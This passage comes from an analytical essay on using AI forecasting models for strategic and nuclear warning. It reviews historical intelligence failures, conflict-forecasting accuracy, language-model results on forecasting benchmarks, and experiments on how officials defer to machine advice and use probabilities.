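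Petrov told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious. The signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) argues that he could override the system because he knew how it might fail, whereas an official given a 94% probability by an opaque model would not know how that model might fail. The article is an opinion piece, but Petrov's account supports this part of it. A user of a strategic model would need to know at least which data it used and how it had failed before.

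The largest difference is time. Analysts with three weeks can ask for new photographs, consult an ally or telephone the adversary, none of which Petrov could do. But Petrov knew after 23 minutes that he had been right, because no missiles had struck. A strategic warning has no such deadline. If the attack does not come this month, a worried leader can still expect it next month, and the adversary has had time to react to the leader's precautions or to hide its own precautions.

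Duty officers also have more experience with warnings than leaders do. In the 18 months to June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences, nearly two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. None was an attack, so the officers had a good sense of how rarely such detections turned out to be real attacks. Hardly any leader has handled more than a few serious strategic warnings.

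### Attacks missed

Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion of 22 June 1941, from Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo and from the British government. He believed that Hitler would not start a second war before defeating Britain, that an ultimatum would come first, and that Britain was trying to draw him into the fighting. A warning from London therefore looked to him like part of a British plot. Days before the invasion, he dismissed a report from a source inside the German air force as disinformation.

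A model free of these assumptions could have tracked the German build-up near the border, which was too large to hide, and its warnings might well have persuaded a less stubborn leader to put his forces on alert. It could not have shown whether Hitler planned to invade or to extort concessions, and British intelligence also took extortion seriously until shortly before the attack. Even a neutral model would have had misleading data, because at the end of May Soviet military intelligence reported about as many German divisions facing Britain as facing the Soviet Union. A model built on Stalin's premise would have counted Britain's survival as evidence against an attack right up to the invasion.

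Israeli military intelligence made a more defensible mistake in 1973. Its officers assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. These assumptions, later known as "the Concept", rested on good secret information about Egyptian thinking. But they became outdated in late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without those weapons. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal the following autumn, Israeli intelligence mistook the buildup for an exercise. It still rated war as unlikely on 5 October, after the Soviet Union had begun to evacuate its advisers' families. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

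The May alarm had damaged Elazar's credibility and strengthened the standing of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, who had correctly rated war unlikely at the time.

Bayes' rule shows how the Concept would have affected a model. Suppose the October evidence was 20 times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. This ratio and the starting probabilities are invented.

| Assumption in the model | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
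| --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt might attack without new weapons | 10% | 69% |
| Egypt is very unlikely to attack without them | 1% | 17% |
| Egypt cannot attack without them | 0% | 0% |

If the builders had put the Concept into the model as a fixed rule, no number of troops at the canal could have changed the result. Leaving the rule out would have helped, but perhaps less than the first row suggests. Egypt had mobilised and exercised repeatedly without going to war, so a classifier trained on that history might have learned to give troop movements no weight even without the rule.

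Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 differs from both cases because the United States publicly predicted it for months. Britain agreed, but French and German officials and many in Kyiv doubted it. The doubters could see the troops in commercial satellite images, but they were sceptical partly because of the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and a Russian build-up in spring 2021 that had not led to an invasion. France's chief of defence staff said afterwards that his country's services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be too costly and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but had mistakenly assumed that Vladimir Putin saw it the same way.

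A model without that assumption could have compared the new build-up with the one in 2021 and flagged differences such as the blood supplies Russia had sent to its forces. The value of that clue suggests the KGB had some reason to watch blood donors. A model that weighed costs and benefits as French analysts did would have repeated their error. Officials in Washington wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, and this mistake may have contributed to their correct warning by making an invasion easier to believe in.

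Before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack, but officers judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan, and a more senior officer dismissed the warning as fanciful. The prevailing view was that Israel had deterred Hamas, which wanted economic relief more than war. Signs of unusual activity the night before the attack led to consultations but not to a general alert.

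Of these cases, a neutral program could have handled this one most easily, because matching an exercise to a written plan is mainly a matter of comparing documents. But the analyst had already made the match, and her superiors did not believe it. They might have found a program's finding harder to dismiss as one person's imagination, or they might have called it a false alarm. According to press accounts, Israeli signals intelligence had also stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year earlier because it considered the effort wasted. This was the reverse of the collection loop, since confidence that nothing would happen reduced the data that could have challenged it. Any model that relied on the remaining data would have had the same gap, even if its builders had no opinion about Hamas.

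### The cases nobody hears about

The false alarms and surprise attacks are a poor guide to whether people should doubt or believe warnings, because historians usually choose these cases for their outcomes. Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are real, and dismiss 90% of both the real and the false ones. They wrongly dismiss 9 real warnings and rightly dismiss 891 false ones, so 99% of their dismissals are correct. A history of surprise attacks would contain only the 9 wrong dismissals, which cannot show by themselves how often doubt is mistaken. The officials' policy could still be a bad one, since a single missed attack may do more harm than hundreds of false alarms.

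Correct warnings that lead to quiet precautions rarely become famous, nor do correct judgements that nothing will happen. A warning that prevents an attack may be recorded as an error. Sadat appears to have considered attacking in May 1973 and then postponed, so Elazar's "false" alarm may have been partly right. This bias in which cases are remembered also affects which indicators analysts choose. After an attack, investigators search the files for signs that preceded it, but nobody searches as carefully for the same signs in months when nothing happened.

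The record of nuclear alarms is sparse for other reasons. The public learned of a false alert on 28 May 1980 only when the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Podvig found almost no documents on Soviet alarms and had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. One obscure incident occurred in 1978, when a radar unit's commander ran a simulated Chinese attack for a visiting official without telling headquarters, and the alarm reached the General Staff. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent a combat-alert order to about thirty missile command centres, and only one obeyed it.

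Every nuclear false alarm on record ended without a nuclear war. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if one had led to war, there might be no historians left to record it.

A model trained on the famous cases would learn from a sample in which warnings of invasion were nearly always right and warnings of nuclear attack were always wrong. To learn how often warnings are right, someone has to record every warning before its outcome is known, including the routine ones. Even NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen could tell Hart and Goldwater only that such messages might occur two or three times a year.

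## How accurate conflict forecasts have been, in tests and in service

Researchers keep the kind of record for civil wars, coups and rebellions that NORAD lacked. They write down a model's forecasts and later count the hits, misses and false alarms. Some models do well on these counts, and in 2026 the best AI systems became roughly as accurate as top human forecasters on general questions about world events. But a model can score well by forecasting that nothing will change. No model has a score for forecasting nuclear attack.

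### Wars that continue and wars that begin

The US Defense Department has paid for conflict models since the 1970s, when its research agency, DARPA, developed the Early Warning and Monitoring System. The system used event data, coded records of who did what to whom, such as one government threatening another. Analysts could look up how two countries had treated each other and check daily for signs of a crisis. The system's documents describe it as still in development and testing, so they are better evidence of what DARPA wanted than of how well the system could forecast.

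Later projects had more precise targets. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the US government, forecast which countries would become unstable. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) described its main model, which used only a few variables. DARPA spent about $40 million between 2007 and 2011 on ICEWS, the Integrated Conflict Early Warning System, which drew on 8.5 million news stories. The ViEWS competition compared models of conflict in Africa. On a smaller scale, Tikuisis, Carment and Samy, in *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, combined slow-changing facts about a country with recent events.

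| Project | Target | Period or lead time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Instability Task Force | The start of instability in any country, 1955–2003 | Two years ahead | Over 80% accuracy |
| ICEWS | Crises, rebellions, insurgencies and ethnic violence in about two dozen Asian and Pacific countries | Programme goal of 6 to 24 months; one team forecast three months ahead | Goal of 70–80% accuracy; the team called its forecasts highly accurate |
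| Tikuisis and colleagues | Highly destabilising events in 25 countries | Half-month periods | Such events occurred in about 6% of periods |
| ViEWS competition | Escalation and de-escalation in Africa | Months ahead | Some models forecast changes in one direction better than in the other |

These figures are hard to interpret without a simple forecast to compare them with. In the data that Tikuisis and colleagues used, always forecasting "no crisis" would have been right about 94% of the time but missed every crisis. When wars are already under way, the equivalent is the "no change" forecast, which assumes that next month will look like this one.

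Suppose that 10 of 100 countries are at war, and that in an average month one war ends and another begins elsewhere. The "no change" forecast is right about 98 countries, and it identifies nine of the ten that are at war the following month. That high detection rate comes entirely from wars that were already under way, because the forecast never predicts a new one.

Suppose a second model catches half of the new wars but also flags five peaceful countries a month by mistake. It makes about 6.5 errors a month instead of 2, so its accuracy is 93.5% rather than 98%. A government that compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the first model, even though only the second gives any warning.

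Strategic warning between nuclear powers is nearly always about whether a war will begin. The Task Force predicted the start of instability, so its result is more relevant than a high score for predicting monthly violence. ICEWS had a mixture of targets, including rebellions, which usually last longer than a month, so some of its short-range accuracy could have come from countries where a rebellion was already going on. Contestants in the ViEWS competition had to forecast escalation, so knowing where the wars already were did not help them much.

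Even with the Task Force's 80% accuracy, most flags are false because new instability is rare. If instability begins in 20 out of 1,000 cases, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those cases and 80% of the rest, only about one flag in 13 is right. That can be good enough for deciding where to send more diplomats or analysts, but it is much too weak to justify an alert.

The US Institute of Peace (USIP) still had a good argument for these models. Governments had long relied on experts who failed to predict major events adequately, and USIP expected quantitative models to improve accuracy greatly. The models should therefore be compared with the experts on the same cases. Balakrishnan and colleagues raise a practical difficulty with this comparison. If a model forecasts stability in Denmark and instability in Niger two years from now, most policymakers would reply that they already knew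 that.

### The Brier score

Percentages of correct answers do not work well for forecasters who give probabilities. Most tests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

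The scores are then averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. A forecaster who gave a 6% chance of crisis in every one of the half-month periods above would be well calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.056. That is better than the 0.081 that elite human forecasters achieved on a well-known general test, even though a forecast that never changes gives no warning. Comparing Brier scores is therefore meaningful only when the forecasters answered the same questions or the scores have been adjusted for difficulty.

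### Language models against the best human forecasters

That general test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have read the answers during training. The institute compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases, including ACLED, which records armed conflict and protest.

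GPT-4.5 was the best language model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Those scores are roughly equivalent to missing every outcome by 32 and 28 percentage points, respectively. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

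AI systems probably caught up with superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system, the leader, was 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in 41% of samples. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the prediction-market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

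The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest each season, with fresh human forecasts, between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. In the scores below, zero means a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better. The figures are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
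| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in the summer of 2026, but their lead was far too small to rule out luck. That September, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that other AI systems came second and fifth. Metaculus forecasters had earlier put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15%, but one win is not enough to tell whether that forecast was bad.

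Adding more bots did not help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. Intelligence agencies that plan to average many models would first need to know which ones are good, and they lack that information for rare events.

### How much of this carries over to geopolitics

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. It points out that ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts from July 2024, made by people working largely alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results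 do not have this weakness and also show a very small gap, so the broad conclusion looks sound.

A more serious objection for strategic warning is that models may be copying existing forecasts. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Repeating the price on these questions is like forecasting "no change", and it is hard to beat. It would score about 71 on ForecastBench's newer scale, where 50 is a coin toss and 100 is perfect. The superforecasters' median is less than five points higher and Cassi's system less than six, while most leaderboard entries do significantly worse than the price.

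Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market. According to the system's explanations, it had relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment argues that the forecasts of such a system will shift whenever the market panics. Something similar could happen in a crisis, where there may be no market but a model can draw on newspapers, think-tank reports and allied assessments. A model that averages the opinions in these sources can be quite accurate, but a leader who has read the same material should not treat its answer as a second opinion.

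The tournaments include questions about war, and one cup had a question on whether the United States would attack Iran. The spring 2026 Metaculus contest had 17 categories, including geopolitics and nuclear risks, but bots and professionals both answered only 99 questions, or fewer than six per category on average. Metaculus did not publish a separate score or a calibration curve for geopolitics. It found that the bot team was somewhat weaker on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), the form a question about an attack would take, and stronger on questions with numeric answers (3.47), but warned that these samples were small.

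The claim that AI forecasts geopolitical events as well as experts do is a reasonable inference from mixed sets of questions, and some informed sceptics have accepted it. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) and called them close to human performance, though he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

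There are two reasons to expect a model to do worse in strategic warning than in these tournaments. First, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are mostly short-range and tend to be of the database type. Second, *EvolveCast*, a study summarised in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), found that language models usually revised their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived, and did so inconsistently. In a crisis, a model that updates too little might be less affected by a false alarm, but it might also be slow to detect a real mobilisation.

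The last reason is that leaders ask conditional questions. They want to know how the chance of an attack would change if they dispersed their bombers, not only how high it is today. Conditional forecasts would help most with the action loop. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025 and found AI systems did significantly worse on them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts interviewed there a year later thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

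Even accurate forecasts help only if people act on them sensibly. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that people who distrust an "11% chance" from a human expert will accept one from a machine. But he offers himself as a counterexample. His movement supports a US–China treaty to slow AI development, and when two AI systems put the chance of one at 1% and 2.2%, he decided the question was probably outside what they were good at. He may have been right, but he noticed that he had rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

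### Why nobody can score a forecast of nuclear attack

No nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons, so there are no correctly predicted attacks to count. Forecasts of such an attack can still receive a Brier score, but the score is almost useless.

Suppose two people had forecast the chance of a nuclear attack between nuclear-armed states every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second such state. If one had always said 0.1% and the other 2%, their average Brier scores after 77 years without an attack would be 0.000001 and 0.0004. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though one forecast was 20 times the other, and always forecasting 0% would have earned a perfect score of 0.

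More years of data improve the estimate only slowly. A run of 77 quiet years would have about a 21% chance if the true risk were 2% a year, and about a 93% chance if it were 0.1%. The nuclear age so far therefore favours the 0.1% figure by only about 4 to 1, and this assumes the risk was the same every year, which it surely wasn't.

A model's forecast during a crisis is even harder to check. If it gives a 30% chance of nuclear attack within a month, testing its calibration would take dozens of similar crises in which it also gave 30%. Its developers can only show that its 30% forecasts of other events, such as conventional invasions, come true about 30% of the time, and assume that the same is true of its forecasts of nuclear attack.

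The assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a model trained on conventional wars correctly forecasts a 30% chance of one, and the same indicators are equally informative about nuclear attack, but the odds of a nuclear attack before any evidence are a hundred times lower. The correct probability of a nuclear attack is then about 0.4%. If the model's builders never made that correction, a model with an excellent record would give the leader a figure about 70 times too high.

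Nobody can confirm a reassuring forecast of 0.4% either, and indicators that mean little before a conventional war might mean a great deal before a nuclear one. A stated probability of nuclear attack is best read as a summary of a model's assumptions about how nuclear crises resemble other events. Leaders can debate those assumptions if someone explains them.

Human experts have no better record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks, including nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. These results are useful evidence about the forecasters, but their probabilities of nuclear war decades from now have not been scored.

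A warning service can score forecasts of the behaviour that comes before an attack. Every week, it could use its models to forecast whether an adversary will call up reservists, end an exercise on schedule or move missile launchers out of garrison. These things happen often enough to give the service a record of false alarms and misses within a few years. The record would show how well a model predicts the adversary's routines, which matters a lot for dismissing false alarms, but not how likely the adversary is to attack.

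### Claims about systems in service

There is much less public evidence about the models governments use than about forecasting tournaments. To judge a success, an outsider needs to know how many warnings the system gave, how many were false, and whether anyone recorded the forecast before the event. A company that warns about each of 40 disputed borders once a year will have warned of any invasion across them.

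The most prominent claim is that Rhombus Power, an American company, used AI to predict Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Balakrishnan and colleagues call these predictions "reportedly accurate", relying on press coverage. They do not say how many other warnings the company issued or mention an outside check. The most useful missing figure is the model's forecast during the Russian build-up of spring 2021. If the model forecast a low risk of invasion then and a high risk the following winter, it could distinguish the two build-ups, whereas a high forecast both times would mean it was only responding to troop numbers. It is also unclear what the model added to the American government's own prediction. According to press reports, Rhombus has explored offering Taiwan a similar service to warn of a Chinese attack.

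**Raven Sentry in Afghanistan.** The US military used Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite an article in *The Economist* and do not report how many of the system's warnings were false. Attacks were frequent, so users could learn by comparing many forecasts with outcomes, which nobody can do for nuclear war. But the war was already under way, and the task was to predict where the next attack would come. A warning that deterred an attack might also have looked like a false alarm.

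These two cases show that serious organisations have tried AI forecasting systems and were pleased with some of the results. Balakrishnan and colleagues overstate this evidence when they write that the cases demonstrate the "clear advantages" AI could have in geopolitical forecasting.

According to second-hand reports, analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases during the India–Pakistan crisis. This is the only claim here in which technology calmed people down. The reports describe the benefit but not the tools' errors. Because the crisis ended without nuclear use, a tool that labelled every movement as routine would also have been right. To judge the tools' accuracy, an outsider would need to see how they classified movements that were not routine.

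The Chinese military has developed a decision-support system called StarSee, which combines intelligence and battlefield information to help commanders make decisions. This description covers the system's purpose but includes no forecasts or accuracy figures. It also does not establish that China uses StarSee for strategic warning or for any nuclear decisions.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". According to Shanahan, he added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. This is a plan, so there are no false alarms to count yet. A faster process is an improvement only if the time saved goes into checking the warning.

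Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were still too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. The models' forecasting has improved a lot since then. Better average scores partly address his concern about skewed output, but they don't make the models less opaque, and a model with a very good average can still fail badly on an unfamiliar case.

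Secrecy explains some of these gaps. An agency that published its warnings would reveal to adversaries what it can detect, so agencies may have scores that they don't release. Without public scores, outsiders have no reason to believe a particular success story over the tournament results.

### The case for AI in strategic warning

The fullest argument for these systems comes from the report by Balakrishnan and colleagues for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It draws on published research and on interviews with officials, academics and companies, mostly in late 2024, and contains no new test of any model.

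The argument for predictive models starts with the limits of human analysts, who are short of time, can read only a fraction of the available material, and may be attached to an existing view of how the world works. They sometimes fail to use a source because they don't know it exists. A model could track troop movements around the clock, cover countries that no analyst is following, and find indicators that nobody thought to put on a list. Even a slightly earlier alert could give a government time to deter an attack or prepare for it.

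According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, how far ahead a model can forecast depends on what it forecasts. Risk scores for whole countries can extend years ahead. Forecasts of an expected event with an uncertain outcome, such as an election, work over weeks or months. Forecasts of where an event will happen, such as where troops will go next, usually extend no more than a week or so ahead and cover a small area. More detailed forecasts therefore give less notice, which is a problem for strategic warning because leaders want both detail and notice. Several of the people Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI would ever identify the moment at which a conflict breaks out. They therefore recommend tracking the conditions for conflict and its likely course once it starts, rather than trying to predict the exact trigger.

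They propose to do this in three phases. Governments would first collect and standardise data on conflicts, then run a varied set of models and have analysts compare the results, and finally build one large simulation. The middle phase might need 1,200 to 1,300 people and $240–460 million a year. They argue that governments should weigh such costs against the harm a surprise attack could do, and against the risk that China builds a system like this first.

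Their list of data problems is long, and they put it at the centre of the plan:

- Most collections of conflict data hold a few dozen cases, or hundreds at best. They would like tens of thousands.
- In some important regions, American and British agencies may not collect the data at all.
- Hardly anyone systematically records what keeps a country stable or calms a crisis down.
- Models trained on open sources lack classified information, and recent events may be missing from their training data.
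- Researchers measure performance in different ways, which makes models hard to compare.
- Some of the decisions that start wars are impulsive or deliberately deceptive.

The shortage of data on stability is the limitation that most directly affects whether a model would reinforce its users' fears, because a model trained on few crises that ended peacefully will tend to overestimate the danger of the next one. Better records of peaceful outcomes would reduce this bias more than a larger model would.

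They also suggest that in the middle phase the models need not be accurate as long as they make analysts think. That standard is fair for a discussion among specialists, who can consider a provocative idea and then discard it, but it is dangerous if the output reaches a leader, who may receive the idea as a percentage.

Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, but they expected that to change quickly. The forecasting results of 2026 support their optimism about the technology, though testing is needed to show whether that optimism is justified for flashpoints. They suggest giving a model the information that analysts had before Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Arab Spring and seeing whether it could have predicted what followed.

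A statistical classifier can be tested on a past crisis if its builders leave that case and everything after it out of the training data. Language models are harder to test this way because their training data includes accounts of crises such as Pearl Harbor. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* describes this leakage as a persistent flaw in tests of geopolitical forecasting, and cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it does not know the outcome does not reliably make it reason as if it didn't. A model could produce a brilliant analysis of Japanese intentions before Pearl Harbor and still be no better than anyone else at forecasting the next crisis. A clean test requires recording the model's forecasts while crises are still going on, which takes years.

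## Experiments on how people use machine warnings

A leader can misuse even an accurate forecast. Most experiments have looked for deference, which means following a machine's advice against one's own judgement. Deference can lead someone to believe a mistaken all-clear as readily as a mistaken alarm. Selective use means accepting the machine's output when it fits an existing belief and discounting it otherwise. This is more worrying in a leader who is already afraid, because it strengthens the existing belief even when the output is mixed.

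Using a model's forecasts selectively can deepen complacency as well as fear. Suppose a model issues two alarms and two all-clears in a month. Each alarm should triple a leader's estimate of the odds of an attack, and each all-clear should divide it by three. A leader who starts out thinking an attack is 10% likely and follows the model every time ends at 10%. A leader who accepts only the alarms ends at 50%, and one who accepts only the all-clears ends at about 1%.

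### Following the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured deference to advice among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

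Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. This understates how often they followed advice they disagreed with, because some recommendations matched the answer they had already given. Horowitz and Kahn made the advice right or wrong at random, and there were two possible answers, so the advice contradicted the participant about half the time. If participants switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46% of those cases. The advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, but the description of the adviser did not reveal this.

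How much people relied on the AI varied with their background in the technology. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after receiving advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, at a middling level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity, such as having read about AI in the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
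| Experience of coding or of using AI applications | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI followed it most. A minister who has had a few briefings on AI might well belong to this group. But the survey compared different people at one moment, so it does not show that any one person's reliance rises and then falls with experience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a pattern that begins with too much trust, whereas in the survey the people with the least background were the most wary.

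Participants changed their answers more often after advice from the human analyst when both advisers were fully tested, but more often after advice from the AI when both were still in testing. Those who had identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five.

Switching is a good use of the advice when it corrects a wrong answer. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowing more about AI therefore seems to help people judge when to follow the advice, which matters more than how often they follow it.

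The experiment provides little evidence on whether people use advice selectively. Its main measure was whether people changed their answers, so advice that agreed with a participant could have made them much more confident without affecting the results. The task was also closer to tactical than to strategic warning. It had a correct answer, and participants had no reason to want the aircraft to be hostile.

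### Experts who questioned the machine

People with more time may defer less. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in which China blockaded Taiwan. The players were experts on technology and the region. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and predict the consequences, they immediately wanted to know more about the system and the reasons for its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. The assistant became "just another voice in the process", and Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions down.

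This is only weak evidence against simple deference. The organisers had brought the players together to think about the effects of AI, so they were more likely than most people to ask how it worked. They also lost nothing by delaying. No other group played the same crisis without the assistant, so there is no way to measure how much the assistant slowed the players down.

The discussions also raised the opposite concern. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that an analyst might hesitate to contradict a system that colleagues think is all-knowing. They add that whichever agency builds the system could gain influence over decisions. In the United States, that would probably be the Defense Department, because the best-funded agencies are likely to build the best systems.

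The exercise also bears on the action loop. When China handed some of its decisions to an AI in the scenario, the players found China's intentions very hard to interpret, because a risky move might have come from a person or a machine. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect policymakers to treat such a move as intended, even though it could be a malfunction. They cite an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accident that killed Americans if the adversary's weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved. Leaders who are properly sceptical of their own model could therefore still read too much into what the adversary's model does.

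### Whether numbers make officials bolder

Predictive models often report percentages, and critics have long feared that numbers make a guess look like a measurement. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages for likelihood. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the critics' fear on 407 officials at two US military colleges, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

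In the first experiment, participants read about proposals such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw the chances in words, such as "likely", and others saw the equivalent percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting until they had more information.

If numbers had any effect, they made people more cautious than words did. Among 199 officials at Air University, average support for the hostage rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Online participants' support for the proposals fell by 0.45 points on average. Among 208 officials at the National War College, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. People who saw numbers felt slightly more confident about their decisions, but this could also be chance.

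Friedman and colleagues do not settle why numbers had this effect. One possibility is that a plan's weaknesses are easier to see in numbers than in words. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the site and "very likely" that soldiers could save them if they were. The rescue sounds more promising in these words than when the two chances are given as 65% and 80%, which multiply to only 52%.

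The results count against the idea that a percentage by itself makes officials reckless. They are less informative about a model that reports a 91% chance of attack, for three reasons:

- The estimates in the scenarios came from human analysts, who stressed that their judgements were subjective and their information incomplete. A program might present the same figure without that caveat.
- The officials were considering an operation of their own, so the cautious choice was to wait. A leader who fears an attack may see an alert as the cautious choice.
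- No version of the rescue put the chance that the hostages were at the site above 80%.

In the second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves, and this time using numbers did cause problems. Those who gave percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who chose from seven phrases. Their Brier scores were also 14% worse. This gap shrank to between 6% and 8% when Friedman and colleagues interpreted the phrases differently, and it was not significant among the more accurate half of participants. But analysts who enter a starting probability into a model must give a number, so some of this excess certainty could get into the forecast.

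### How sure officials are to begin with

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured this certainty on a much larger scale. In the study, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

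Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they knew something about the subjects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

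Officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever possibility they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but they came to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 pairs. With a similar bias in strategic warning, officials could give a 55% chance that an adversary is preparing an attack if asked about an attack, and a 55% chance that it is only holding an exercise if asked about an exercise. Leaders usually ask about the attack, so the bias would tend to make an attack seem more likely than it is.

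Overconfidence of this kind could lead officials to underrate a good model. If an official feels 90% sure of an attack and a well-calibrated model puts the probability at 57%, the official may decide that the model is missing something. A poorly calibrated model that put it at 90% would seem more accurate.

The survey measured quick intuitions, and Friedman warns that officials put more effort into real decisions. An earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident, so careful drafting and review may remove overconfidence or reverse it. A leader reacting to a forecast during a crisis may not have time for that care, though brief training reduces overconfidence.

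### Advice that agrees with the user

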